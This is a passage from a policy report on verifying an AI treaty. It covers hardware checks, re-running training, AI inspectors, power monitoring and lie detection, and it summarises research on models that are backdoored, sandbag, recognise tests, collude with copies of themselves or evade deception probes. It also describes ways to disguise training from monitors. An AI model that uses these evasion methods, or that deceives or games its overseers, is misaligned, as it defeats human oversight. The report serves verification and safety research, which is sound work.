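If a detector couldn't catch coached volunteers lying when they stood to lose a bonus, that would be fairly conclusive, and there would be little reason to use up a treaty's political capital on testing ministers with it. A success would leave more doubt, because no ethical trial could threaten people with prison or put their families at risk, and nobody knows whether that kind of fear makes a lie easier to detect or only makes honest people look guilty.

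## Whether AI can inspect a rival's code and chips without exposing its secrets

Inspectors who can't tell whether a researcher is lying may do better to check the researcher's computers. But those computers also hold the lab's most valuable secrets, such as its code, its training data and the model itself. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that software has an advantage over human inspectors, because both sides can read a program beforehand and confirm that it will release only the agreed result, whereas nobody can make a person forget what they saw. An AI inspector is harder to check, because nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a model the way they can read a program. A simpler program around the AI can still control what leaves the machine.

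Suppose a Chinese lab declares one training run. The treaty limits runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and forbids new training methods. American inspectors want to confirm that the run followed both rules, but the lab doesn't want them to see how it trains its models.

### Fixing the record

During training, the lab saves 10,000 snapshots of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. It also records its code and the data used to train the model between consecutive checkpoints. The lab keeps these files and gives the inspectors only a fingerprint of each.

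A fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, so the inspectors learn nothing about the lab's methods. But the lab can't later swap a file for a more innocent-looking version without the inspectors noticing.

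A dishonest lab could still invent the whole record before fingerprinting it. To catch this, the inspectors have parts of the training rerun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this technique, called proof-of-learning. Applying the recorded code and data to checkpoint 4,016 should produce checkpoint 4,017. An invented series of checkpoints would usually fail this test.

### How many segments to check

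Re-running everything would take as much computing power as the original run, so the inspectors re-run only segments picked at random. They pick the segments after the lab has handed over every fingerprint, because otherwise the lab could prepare honest files for those segments and fake the rest.

If a share q of the segments break the rule, one random check misses the violation with probability 1 − q, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one bad segment is therefore:

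1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 1% of a run's segments break the rule, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the run's length. Cankaya and colleagues give a stricter example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a bad segment. If checks detect only half of the bad segments they examine, 300 checks succeed about 78% of the time, and the inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%.

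Random checks are also much better at catching sustained violations than brief ones. The first competent check would catch a lab that used a forbidden method throughout the run. But if the lab tried the method in only one of 10,000 segments, 300 checks would miss it 97% of the time, and one segment might be enough for an experiment.

In this example, 300 checks repeat 3% of the run. If the lab trained on 10,000 chips for 100 days, the inspectors would need about 300 similar chips for the same period. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed for the checks, but the lab would have to store more checkpoints. At a common level of precision, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints take up about 20 petabytes.

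### Hardware that both sides trust

The lab won't send its checkpoints to an American computer, and the inspectors won't believe a result from a Chinese one. They need trusted hardware, a computer that both sides believe will do exactly the agreed calculation and reveal only the result.

The closest commercial technology is confidential computing, which shields data from a computer's owner while the chip processes it. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks they could use the same approach at scale today for commercial models. But the industry designed confidential computing for ordinary customers, and he wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined effort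 by the United States or China to break it.

For more sensitive secrets, he favours the separate, jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed. The lab would bring its files there, and the computers would first confirm that the files matched the fingerprints. The inspectors would also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

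Someone still has to make the chips for this data centre, and no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues. An attacker could hide a flaw in a bought-in part of the design, subtly alter the silicon or substitute a different chip inside the package, and a software update could not repair any of these.

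Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem for fingerprinting. In their design, a passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre so that both sides receive the same signal. Each side can then check the fingerprints on a computer it trusts, and the lab can confirm that the inspectors received nothing else. But the design only collects evidence, and re-running the training still requires a secure cluster that can hold the lab's full model.

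Another proposal, FlexHEG, would put a guard processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. If anyone opened the case, the processor would wipe its secrets, perhaps by blowing fuses. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described FlexHEG as a proposal in April 2026.

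### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Even perfect hardware may not reproduce the lab's result exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

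AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add up many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. A tiny difference in one parameter completely changes a checkpoint's fingerprint. The inspectors would therefore have to compare the checkpoints themselves and accept small differences, which gives a cheat some room to hide changes. If they set the tolerance too tightly, honest labs will fail. If 1% of honest segments failed by accident, for example, the same formula shows that 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 95% of honest runs.

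Researchers have made more progress with inference, where a finished model answers questions, than with training. A chatbot chooses each word partly at random, so two honest runs can give different answers. *DiFR* (2025) avoids this by having both sides use the same seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. An honest re-run should then choose almost the same words, which leaves a dishonest provider very little freedom to alter the output undetected. Training is harder to reproduce because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

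Baker and colleagues warn that a match can also be misleading if someone has designed the code or data to get past the re-run. For example, a lab could declare its training data truthfully but hide material that trains a forbidden skill among millions of ordinary documents. The re-run would match, but inspectors would still have to find out what the model learned from the data.

### Letting an AI inspector read the code

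A successful re-run confirms which code the lab used. To check whether the treaty allows that code, an AI inspector in this example would run on the trusted hardware, compare the code and logs with a library of known training methods, and release one of three verdicts: "complies", "doesn't comply" or "unclear". The machine would then delete its copy of the files. Amodo lists proof of secure erasure, which would confirm the deletion, among the supporting technologies that some schemes need.

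Scher would extend this to all production and research code, experiment logs and research documents at organisations that might do restricted research. People would look at this material only when the AI flagged something. The AI inspector would also have to be honest and hard to fool, which is a separate problem.

Very little information can escape through short verdicts. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 300 of them carry less than 40 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a two-terabyte model. But even a few bits can be valuable if the inspectors choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so inspectors who could write a new question every day might work out the planned size of the lab's next model within three weeks. Both sides would need to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the inspectors could ask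 them.

The timing of verdicts could also reveal how often a lab runs experiments, a risk Daley raised about summary reports. A single monthly verdict on all of that month's work would avoid this but delay any warning of a violation.

False alarms would harm an honest lab more. Scher's example of a finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm". If that is wrong, the lab may have to show its code to human inspectors to clear itself. A rival that wanted to see the code would then have a reason to prefer an AI inspector that raised too many alarms. One remedy might be to have a second AI inspector, chosen by the accused side, review each alarm inside the same sealed machine before any person sees the code.

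### Rules that an AI inspector can apply

The ban on new training methods can be hard to apply because it isn't always clear what counts as new. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and engineers often change the size of those steps. Halving the step size midway through a run is ordinary tuning. But a new formula that sets the step size automatically might be a new method or a slight variation on a published one, and American and Chinese officials could disagree in good faith about which it is.

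Scher's example of a rule that is much easier to apply is a 5% cap on the share of computer code in a model's training data. Inspectors could still argue about what counts as code, but most cases would be clear. However, a lab may be able to meet the limit and still build a model that is very good at AI research.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately an AI inspector applies a rule like either of these. Many programmers already use AI tools to review code, but these tools mostly look for bugs and security holes. Scher thinks some could be adapted.

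A useful test would be to have American and Chinese experts separately classify several thousand real code changes. If the two groups disagreed about 20% of the changes, no AI inspector could agree with both on more than 80%. The negotiators would then need to improve the classification rule before anyone tried to improve the AI.

### Accounting for every chip and every file

So far the inspectors have checked only the work that the lab declared, but the same chips could have done undeclared work at other times. To rule this out, inspectors can add up the chip-hours that the declared work needed and see how many are left over, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

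Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the declared work accounts for 6.9 million. The other 300,000 hours might be repairs and waiting time. But if the chips are H100s that each manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours could also supply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP of secret work. That is less than half a percent of the treaty's limit on training runs, so the gap would matter little under a limit on large runs. It would matter far more under a ban on research, because it is about 400 times the 10²¹ FLOP or so that, by Scher's figures, is often enough to develop a new method.

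Power meters can help narrow the gap, since idle chips use less electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a given record of power use. Kimpson (2026) notes in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that this limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps to detect the results of secret work. If a data centre trains a forbidden model, someone has to get the model out of the building, and the taps would keep a record of anything sent over the wires.

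A cheat might hide messages in the timing of data packets or in spare fields that network equipment normally ignores. The device would therefore change each packet's timing and overwrite the spare fields with random numbers. The two sides would generate these numbers together so that neither could choose them. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

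The design doesn't stop hidden messages from coming in, because customers can type whatever they like. Guards would also have to make sure that nobody carried a hard drive out of the building. This could work quite well against the theft of a huge model, but it would do much less against restricted research, because a researcher might be able to memorise a new training method.

An AI inspector can review only the code it receives, and Scher admits that outsiders would struggle to confirm that the right review took place every time. A researcher could, for example, keep forbidden code on a laptop. Fingerprints would help if that code reached a large cluster, because inspectors could require every program there to match one the AI inspector had approved. Scher considers this kind of check especially valuable because it could stop a covert project from using large declared clusters to scale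 up its discoveries.

### Telling training from inference

A treaty might allow a data centre to run finished models but not to train new ones. Inspectors could enforce this without reading any code, because training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, and running a finished model does not. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another, while their link to everything else would be fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers but too slow for the data of a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to watch the cables.

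Training also leaves traces in a chip's power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the readings Nvidia chips already produce about their power, temperature and memory. The chips' owner controls the software that reports these readings, so special hardware would have to protect them from tampering. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

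| Study | Main result | Where it was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip | Caught about 43% of the hardest disguised training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | Caught 48–88% of the hardest disguised training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training, including disguised training | Missed hidden training when the reference recordings were corrupt |
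| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute samples |

In the two studies of real chips, the disguise that worked best was to train a small set of extra parameters in short bursts and run inference the rest of the time. But the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step so that power use was less regular. In small experiments, a lab that did this needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train a model equally well, and the meter would still catch at least 87% of such runs within a day.

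Kimpson's method learns from recordings of permitted work and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of disguised training. In a day of tests, it caught all 188 scored bursts of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. But the lab controls the chip during the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson slipped 18 samples of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the method missed all of the training in his best-hidden run. No alarm revealed the problem, and the method still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Inspectors would have to ensure that the lab trained nothing during the recordings, and then test the method with well-disguised training.

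These results may not carry over to other equipment or other kinds of work. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One missed his best-hidden training run completely, and the other caught it but also classified every sample of a model reading its prompts as training. His model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, while frontier models run on many thousands. The data-centre study used no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

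Monitoring many chips would also produce many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of which was idle time. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when hundreds of chips raised the alarm together, which would help them find a large training run but not a small experiment.

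A probe that detects violations can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters. Their probe took ten million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. The simulated data-centre meter needed only two readings a second, a rate that would presumably reveal much less. A treaty could set a maximum reading rate, and each side could try to steal secrets from its own chips at that rate before agreeing to it.

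### Screening what people ask the models

The difference between training and inference will matter less as AI systems take over research. A trained model could design forbidden training methods while a power meter showed only permitted inference. Scher therefore suggests using classifiers to screen models' prompts, tool use and answers. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so he expects adding restricted research to be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder.

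Restricted requests would probably be rare. Suppose a company handles 100 million requests a day and 100 of them involve restricted research. A classifier that flags 90% of the restricted requests and 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 90 violations and about 100,000 innocent requests. People couldn't read all of these, and customers wouldn't want foreign inspectors reading their requests.

A second AI inspector could read the flagged requests inside a sealed machine. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would still flag about 81 violations and 100 innocent requests. That is a manageable number, but two AI models may well make the same mistakes. Users could also split a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions or disguise its purpose.

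Scher's alternative is to let chips run only approved models, which a chip could recognise by their fingerprints. But before approving a model, the treaty body would have to establish that it couldn't do restricted research, and there is no reliable way to do this yet. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. Whichever approach a treaty used, it would have to cover nearly all relevant chips, because running a model takes far fewer of them than training one.

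### What is ready

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, started a workshop in Berkeley for people who want to build these inspection tools. About 40 attended over two days, according to Cankaya's report *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. They mostly agreed on a first version, in which a lab declares its work and inspectors check the declaration using devices fitted around existing chips and a secure cluster that limits what information can leave. They also planned small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

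The participants hadn't worked out how to move confidential files into the secure cluster without giving spies a new target, or how each side could physically protect its equipment from the other. They also found that the strictest security standards for AI labs may require them to encrypt traffic inside the data centre, which would make it harder to interpret what a tap records.

Cankaya wrote that mainland China had essentially no community of researchers working on treaty verification. That may be starting to change. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, was written by both Chinese and Western researchers. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Resident auditors seem to belong to the first, fingerprints and re-runs to the second,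 and monitoring equipment built into data centres to the third.

Shih and colleagues say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussions with governments and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools together. Joint development may matter as much as the quality of the tools, since neither country is likely to put its best models inside a machine that only the other has tested.

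Governments wouldn't have to wait for all of this technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and resident auditors could read code that no sealed machine can yet handle. But the auditors would remember what they read, so a government that wanted a deal soon would have to decide which secrets it was willing to reveal to them.

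## Whether the AI systems involved can themselves be believed

An AI inspector in a sealed machine releases only its verdict, so nobody outside can see how it reached that verdict. If an American company built the inspector, Chinese officials will wonder whether it is biased toward American labs. Inspectors may also want evidence from the lab's own models, which they could get by testing what the models can do or asking them what they have worked on. Either way, a government would be relying on a system that its rival may have helped to train.

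### An inspector with a hidden loyalty

*AI Integrity*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, describes several ways to corrupt a model. The mildest is a general political slant, which ordinary testing finds fairly easily. A backdoor is worse because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that only the attacker knows. Simple backdoors are already feasible. The most sophisticated attack would give the model a secret loyalty, so that it served the attacker's interests without instructions. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious training data can also plant a backdoor, so the attacker may not have to run the training.

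*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) describes a model with a similar flaw, built by the research non-profit FAR.AI. The model judges whether other models' answers are dangerous. It is accurate on nearly everything, but it always judges a transcript safe when a copy of itself is the one helping with bioweapons, even though no label identifies who wrote the transcript. An AI treaty inspector could fail in the same way if a lab's engineers had used the same model to write the code it inspects.

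In the earlier example, where a head start was worth 10, inspectors had to catch about 78% of violations to make honesty the better choice. A rigged inspector that caught 90% of Chinese violations and 10% of American ones would deter only China, while Chinese officials believed that both sides faced the same risk of being caught.

If a country suspects that an AI inspector has been rigged, it will be less reassured when the inspector clears a lab, even if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that an American lab is cheating, and an inspector that catches 90% of violations clears the lab. China's estimate should fall to about 2%. If China also thinks there is a 50% chance that a cheating lab would have rigged the inspector, its estimate should fall only to about 12%.

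### Who supplies the inspector

In past treaties between two countries, the parties usually inspected each other rather than using a neutral inspector. *Who Watches?*, a study of 31 agreements, finds that they did so in 58 of 61 bilateral verification mechanisms. Agreements among many countries used a treaty body or an outside organisation about half the time.

The bilateral pattern would suit AI inspectors quite well. If an American model checks Chinese labs and a Chinese model checks American ones, neither country has to worry that an inspector will be too lenient towards labs from its own country. The American model might still leak China's secrets or raise false alarms, although the sealed machine and a second inspector chosen by China would help. If the two models disagreed, human inspectors could look at only the disputed lines of code.

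Neither country is likely to give the other its best model, so the inspecting models might be weaker than the systems whose work they check. FAR.AI's team trained a model to cheat on simple programming problems by writing code that passed only the one test it had seen, then adding a dubious argument for doing so. A small monitoring model accepted this code even when warned about that trick. Comments in a lab's code could be equally persuasive to an inspecting model.

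The two countries could instead train an inspector together, agreeing on the data and watching the training. Each would then have to check the other's data for backdoors, and no known test can prove that a large model has none. Using a published model from before the treaty negotiations would be cheaper, and its maker would have had less reason to rig it, but its training data would include less about recent training methods.

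Both sides would still need to know that the agreed model produced each verdict. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment, because repeated computations and cross-checks expose tampering. A similar check could show that nobody had swapped the agreed model for another, but not that the agreed model was fair.

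Better AI wouldn't remove the political problem. In one scenario Scher and Thiergart imagine, a superhuman AI designs and runs the monitoring, but the system still needs substantial trust and political support.

### Several inspectors and planted violations

Using models from different makers is a good defence against deliberate bias, since an American and a Chinese company are unlikely to have built the same bias into their models. It is a weaker defence against unintended errors, because different models can fail on the same questions. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared models on a set of trivia questions, one model failed to answer about 23% of all the questions, but about 96% of those that another model couldn't answer.

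The overlap found on trivia may not carry over to code review, but a similar overlap there would be serious. If two inspectors each missed 23% of violations independently, about 5% of violations would get past both. If 96% of the violations one inspector missed were also missed by the other, about 22% would get past both, and the second inspector would catch almost nothing that the first had missed.

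The parties could measure these gaps by planting violations among the files in the sealed machine. If an inspector caught all 300 planted violations, the parties could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of violations like those. It might still miss other kinds, and a backdoor in the inspector would probably go undetected unless one of the planted files happened to contain the trigger.

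To test an AI inspector for bias, the parties should plant violations written by every model that the labs use, including the inspector itself. They could also submit the same violation in several versions, each rewritten by a different company's model, and compare the verdicts. Changing the lab's name on the file wouldn't be enough, because FAR.AI's monitor showed bias even without being given a name.

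### Models that recognise a test

Scher suggests that a treaty might allow only models that score below a set threshold on tests of AI research ability. Tests could also reveal hidden work. If the treaty has frozen both computing power and research, an unexplained jump in scores would suggest that someone is still making progress.

A high score on a well-guarded test is hard to fake, but a low score may only reflect sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability. Inspectors can reduce sandbagging by training a copy of the model on correct answers and retesting it. FAR.AI's team says it isn't clear whether anything similar would work for tests of how a model tends to behave.

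A model that recognises a test can hold back during it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, showed several Google models scenarios from MASK, a widely used honesty test. In one, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents there are secure. The larger, newer models mostly judged such instructions unlikely in real use, and judged instructions from real customers much more plausible. When asked to guess the job of a MASK scenario's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was AI safety researcher.

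Smith and colleagues admit that asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may itself make it notice that the scenario is artificial. Models also seem to be getting better at recognizing tests, and Scher, citing 2026 reports from AI developers, writes that the field has no tests that work reliably on them. He concludes that test scores can justify further investigation but can't settle whether a lab has complied. Inspectors might do better with tasks copied from the lab's real work, which a model would find harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

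### How deception detection works

Deception detection means judging from a model's outputs or internal activity whether it is stating what it represents as false. There are three main approaches:

- **Follow-up questions.** Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues put a series of questions to a model straight after a suspected lie. The questions can have nothing to do with the lie. A simple program learns how the pattern of yes and no answers differs after lies and after honest statements.
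- **A second model as judge.** The judge reads the conversation, often including the reasoning that the first model wrote out before answering.
- **A probe.** This is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

A model computes thousands of numbers for each word it reads or writes. To build a simple probe, researchers record these numbers while the model gives many honest and dishonest answers, then average the numbers for each group. The probe scores a new answer by how close its numbers are to each average. Researchers also have to choose the score that triggers an alarm, for example one that only 1% of ordinary answers reach.

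FAR.AI's team points out that a simple probe can't collude with the model it checks because it has no goals of its own. It is also small enough for both sides of a treaty to examine completely, unlike an AI inspector.

### What the detectors catch

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports the largest comparison of lie detectors. The researchers first instructed 31 models to lie about facts the models knew. The detectors did fairly well, and generally did better on more capable models.

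Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, treated its user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. They kept only the cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 50%.

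| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe reading the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 85% | 50% |

An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 82% on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues chose only cases where the reasoning already showed the truth.

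A treaty would mostly depend on the right-hand column, because a lab with something to hide can train its models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could still be useful as one tool among several. They also rechecked an earlier result for the first probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73%.

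Liars' Bench, a collection of test cases that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, had already supported the same conclusion. It covers models told to lie and models trained to lie. To find out what a model believes, its developers ask the same question several times without pressure to lie, then count a later answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answer. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes and follow-up questions both scored near chance in many of the collection's settings.

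Those scores are hard to interpret because the labels may be wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that evaluating a detector properly requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and that such examples are scarce. In one Liars' Bench setting, a user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct one would help them build a bioweapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie. But when Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma 3, it often gave the wrong letter, then explained that it had done so on purpose, which is unlikely to deceive the user.

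Instructions can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have been sincerely wrong, in which case a lie detector would be correct not to flag its false statement.

Training detectors on more kinds of lie hasn't made them reliable on new kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and measured how often a detector scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer. Training raised this from 60% to 95% for kinds of lie in the training data, but it reached only 70–75% for other kinds. Asking a large model whether the conversation contained a lie worked better, at 98–99%, but nobody had trained that model to conceal anything.

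A contest in July 2026 produced similarly high scores. EleutherAI, which competed against 18 other teams, got most of its success from a small model that answered each question itself and then checked the suspect's claims. This works when the lie is about something the model knows, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, but it wouldn't work on a lab's claim that it did no restricted research in March, because the model has no independent knowledge of what the lab did. All five simple probes that EleutherAI tested also failed badly on at least one new dataset, scoring lies as less deceptive than honest answers.

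### Training against a detector

A lab might use a lie detector while training its model, either to make the model more honest or to get it past the inspectors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied whether such training makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. Their dataset has about 65,000 scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

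Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the scenarios and used it to help score answers in the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1. If a model lied at random, honesty would score higher on average once the probe detected more than a third of lies, the same threshold as in this report's first example of two rivals.

In practice, the threshold was about twice as high. When the model learned by trying out its own answers, it lied more than 85% of the time if the probe caught fewer than roughly 70% of lies. Nearly all of those lies went undetected. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in only 8% of its answers. The random-lying calculation fails because a model that can experiment learns which lies get through. States might similarly learn which violations get past inspections, which is a reason to treat all the earlier thresholds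 as minimums.

Two other conditions favoured honesty. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. So did some models that could experiment but were heavily penalised for drifting away from an honest starting version. Cundy and Gleave used small models and one set of scenarios, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier systems.

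Some researchers recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted. This is harder under a treaty because the lab's government will want to examine any detector before accepting its results, and the lab could then train against it. Inspectors could avoid this by agreeing in advance on how to build a probe, but building it only after the lab had handed over a fingerprint of its model. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each model anyway.

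Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Smith and colleagues consider this reasoning sound evidence for current models, but expect that future ones may reason more without writing it down, or stop using ordinary language. Cooney and colleagues add that more capable models may get better at controlling what they write. However, FAR.AI's team cites recent work in which models struggled to hide their reasoning on hard problems. A treaty could require permitted models to keep reasoning in readable text, although that might make them slower or less capable.

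### Models as witnesses

If a lab's AI systems write its code and run its experiments, they may have taken part in any restricted research, and inspectors could ask them about it. Nobody seems to have tested such questioning, so the case for and against it rests on argument.

The first difficulty is that a language model may have no memory of what it did. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so a fresh copy can describe last month's conversations only if the lab saved the transcripts or trained the model on them. If inspectors have the transcripts, an AI inspector can read them directly instead of questioning the model. The model might help by explaining what an obscure piece of code was for, but its explanation could be a guess. Hopkins and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in which a star marked one answer. Some models picked the starred wrong answer, then gave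 a plausible reason that never mentioned the star, possibly because they had no access to the real cause of their choice.

Models would be more useful to inspectors if the lab had trained them on its internal code. Inspectors could give a model the first half of a file and see whether it completed a forbidden algorithm. They wouldn't have to believe anything the model said about itself, but they would need to rule out that it had learned the algorithm from published work.

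The lab could also retrain a model before the inspectors arrived to question it. FAR.AI's team built a model that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and convincingly denies having this goal unless the questioner gives a password. Regular fingerprinting of models would let inspectors demand the version that the lab was using on a particular day, but only if the lab had kept it. Models at a declared site would also have no information about a covert project elsewhere.

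In other respects a model is a better witness than an engineer. It has no family to threaten, and inspectors can question many copies and read their internal activity. They could also try to make a copy more honest before questioning it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got their best results from prompts that encourage honesty and from training on general examples that discourage deception. But copies of one model share the same training and gaps, so even a thousand of them count as only one witness. Models can also confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues had to screen out cases in which an honest model said it had lied.

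Researchers could test how reliable this testimony is. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers discussed how to test detectors. The group working on test design most favoured a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a hidden task and another team tries to uncover the task by questioning the model. In a version for a treaty, some teams could use AI assistants for restricted research while others used them for permitted work, and all the teams could retrain their assistants before questioning.

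Questioning models would also raise fewer legal problems than questioning staff. The American law on polygraphs protects employees, not models. Scher argues for similar reasons that intensive monitoring of AI systems meets fewer moral and legal objections. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the US Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers a language model's text as the product of a tool, and not necessarily as the speech of an entity with its own rights.

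The people who use an AI model have rights, and the model's records contain what they asked for and often what they were thinking. A treaty could limit inspectors to asking what the model did, not who requested it, but inspectors who found a violation would immediately want to know who had requested it.

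## Whether a secret AI project could stay hidden

Fingerprints, power meters and AI inspectors are only useful at data centres that inspectors know about, so inspectors must first find any that a government builds without reporting. Scher considers three kinds of violator, which would leave very different traces: a state with a secret programme and its own data centres, an established lab that inspectors already visit, and a small group of researchers with few resources.

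| Trace | State with its own data centre | Known lab cheating at a declared site | Small group with few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Thousands of chips missing from sales records | None | A handful, perhaps bought second-hand |
| Power and heat | Megawatts, all day and night | Lost among the site's normal use | About as much as a few car chargers |
| Construction | Visible from space, unless it reuses or disguises a building | None | None |
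| Hiring | Experts who leave known jobs | Staff with no clear declared task | Almost none |
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Spending that declared work doesn't explain | Within reach of a rich individual |
| Network traffic | Little, if the site works offline | Files leaving the building | Looks like anyone else's |
| People who know | Possibly hundreds | Dozens, some of whom meet inspectors | A few |

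AI can help with most of this detection work by comparing far more satellite images, customs records, job advertisements and electricity bills than human analysts could review, but it can only find traces that someone has recorded.

### A state with its own data centre

Chips are a good place to start looking for a secret AI project, because any large project needs them and few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, used public sources to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not linked to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

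A million chips is about 5% of the total, over three times the 1.5% that Plan A expects to stay hidden. Governments could probably do better than Epoch because they could order Nvidia and its customers to hand over their sales records, though they would also face sellers who had falsified those records. The earlier estimate that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 suggests that many chips already get past American controls. It is hard to measure how well investigators detect smuggling because nobody has a complete list of smuggled chips.

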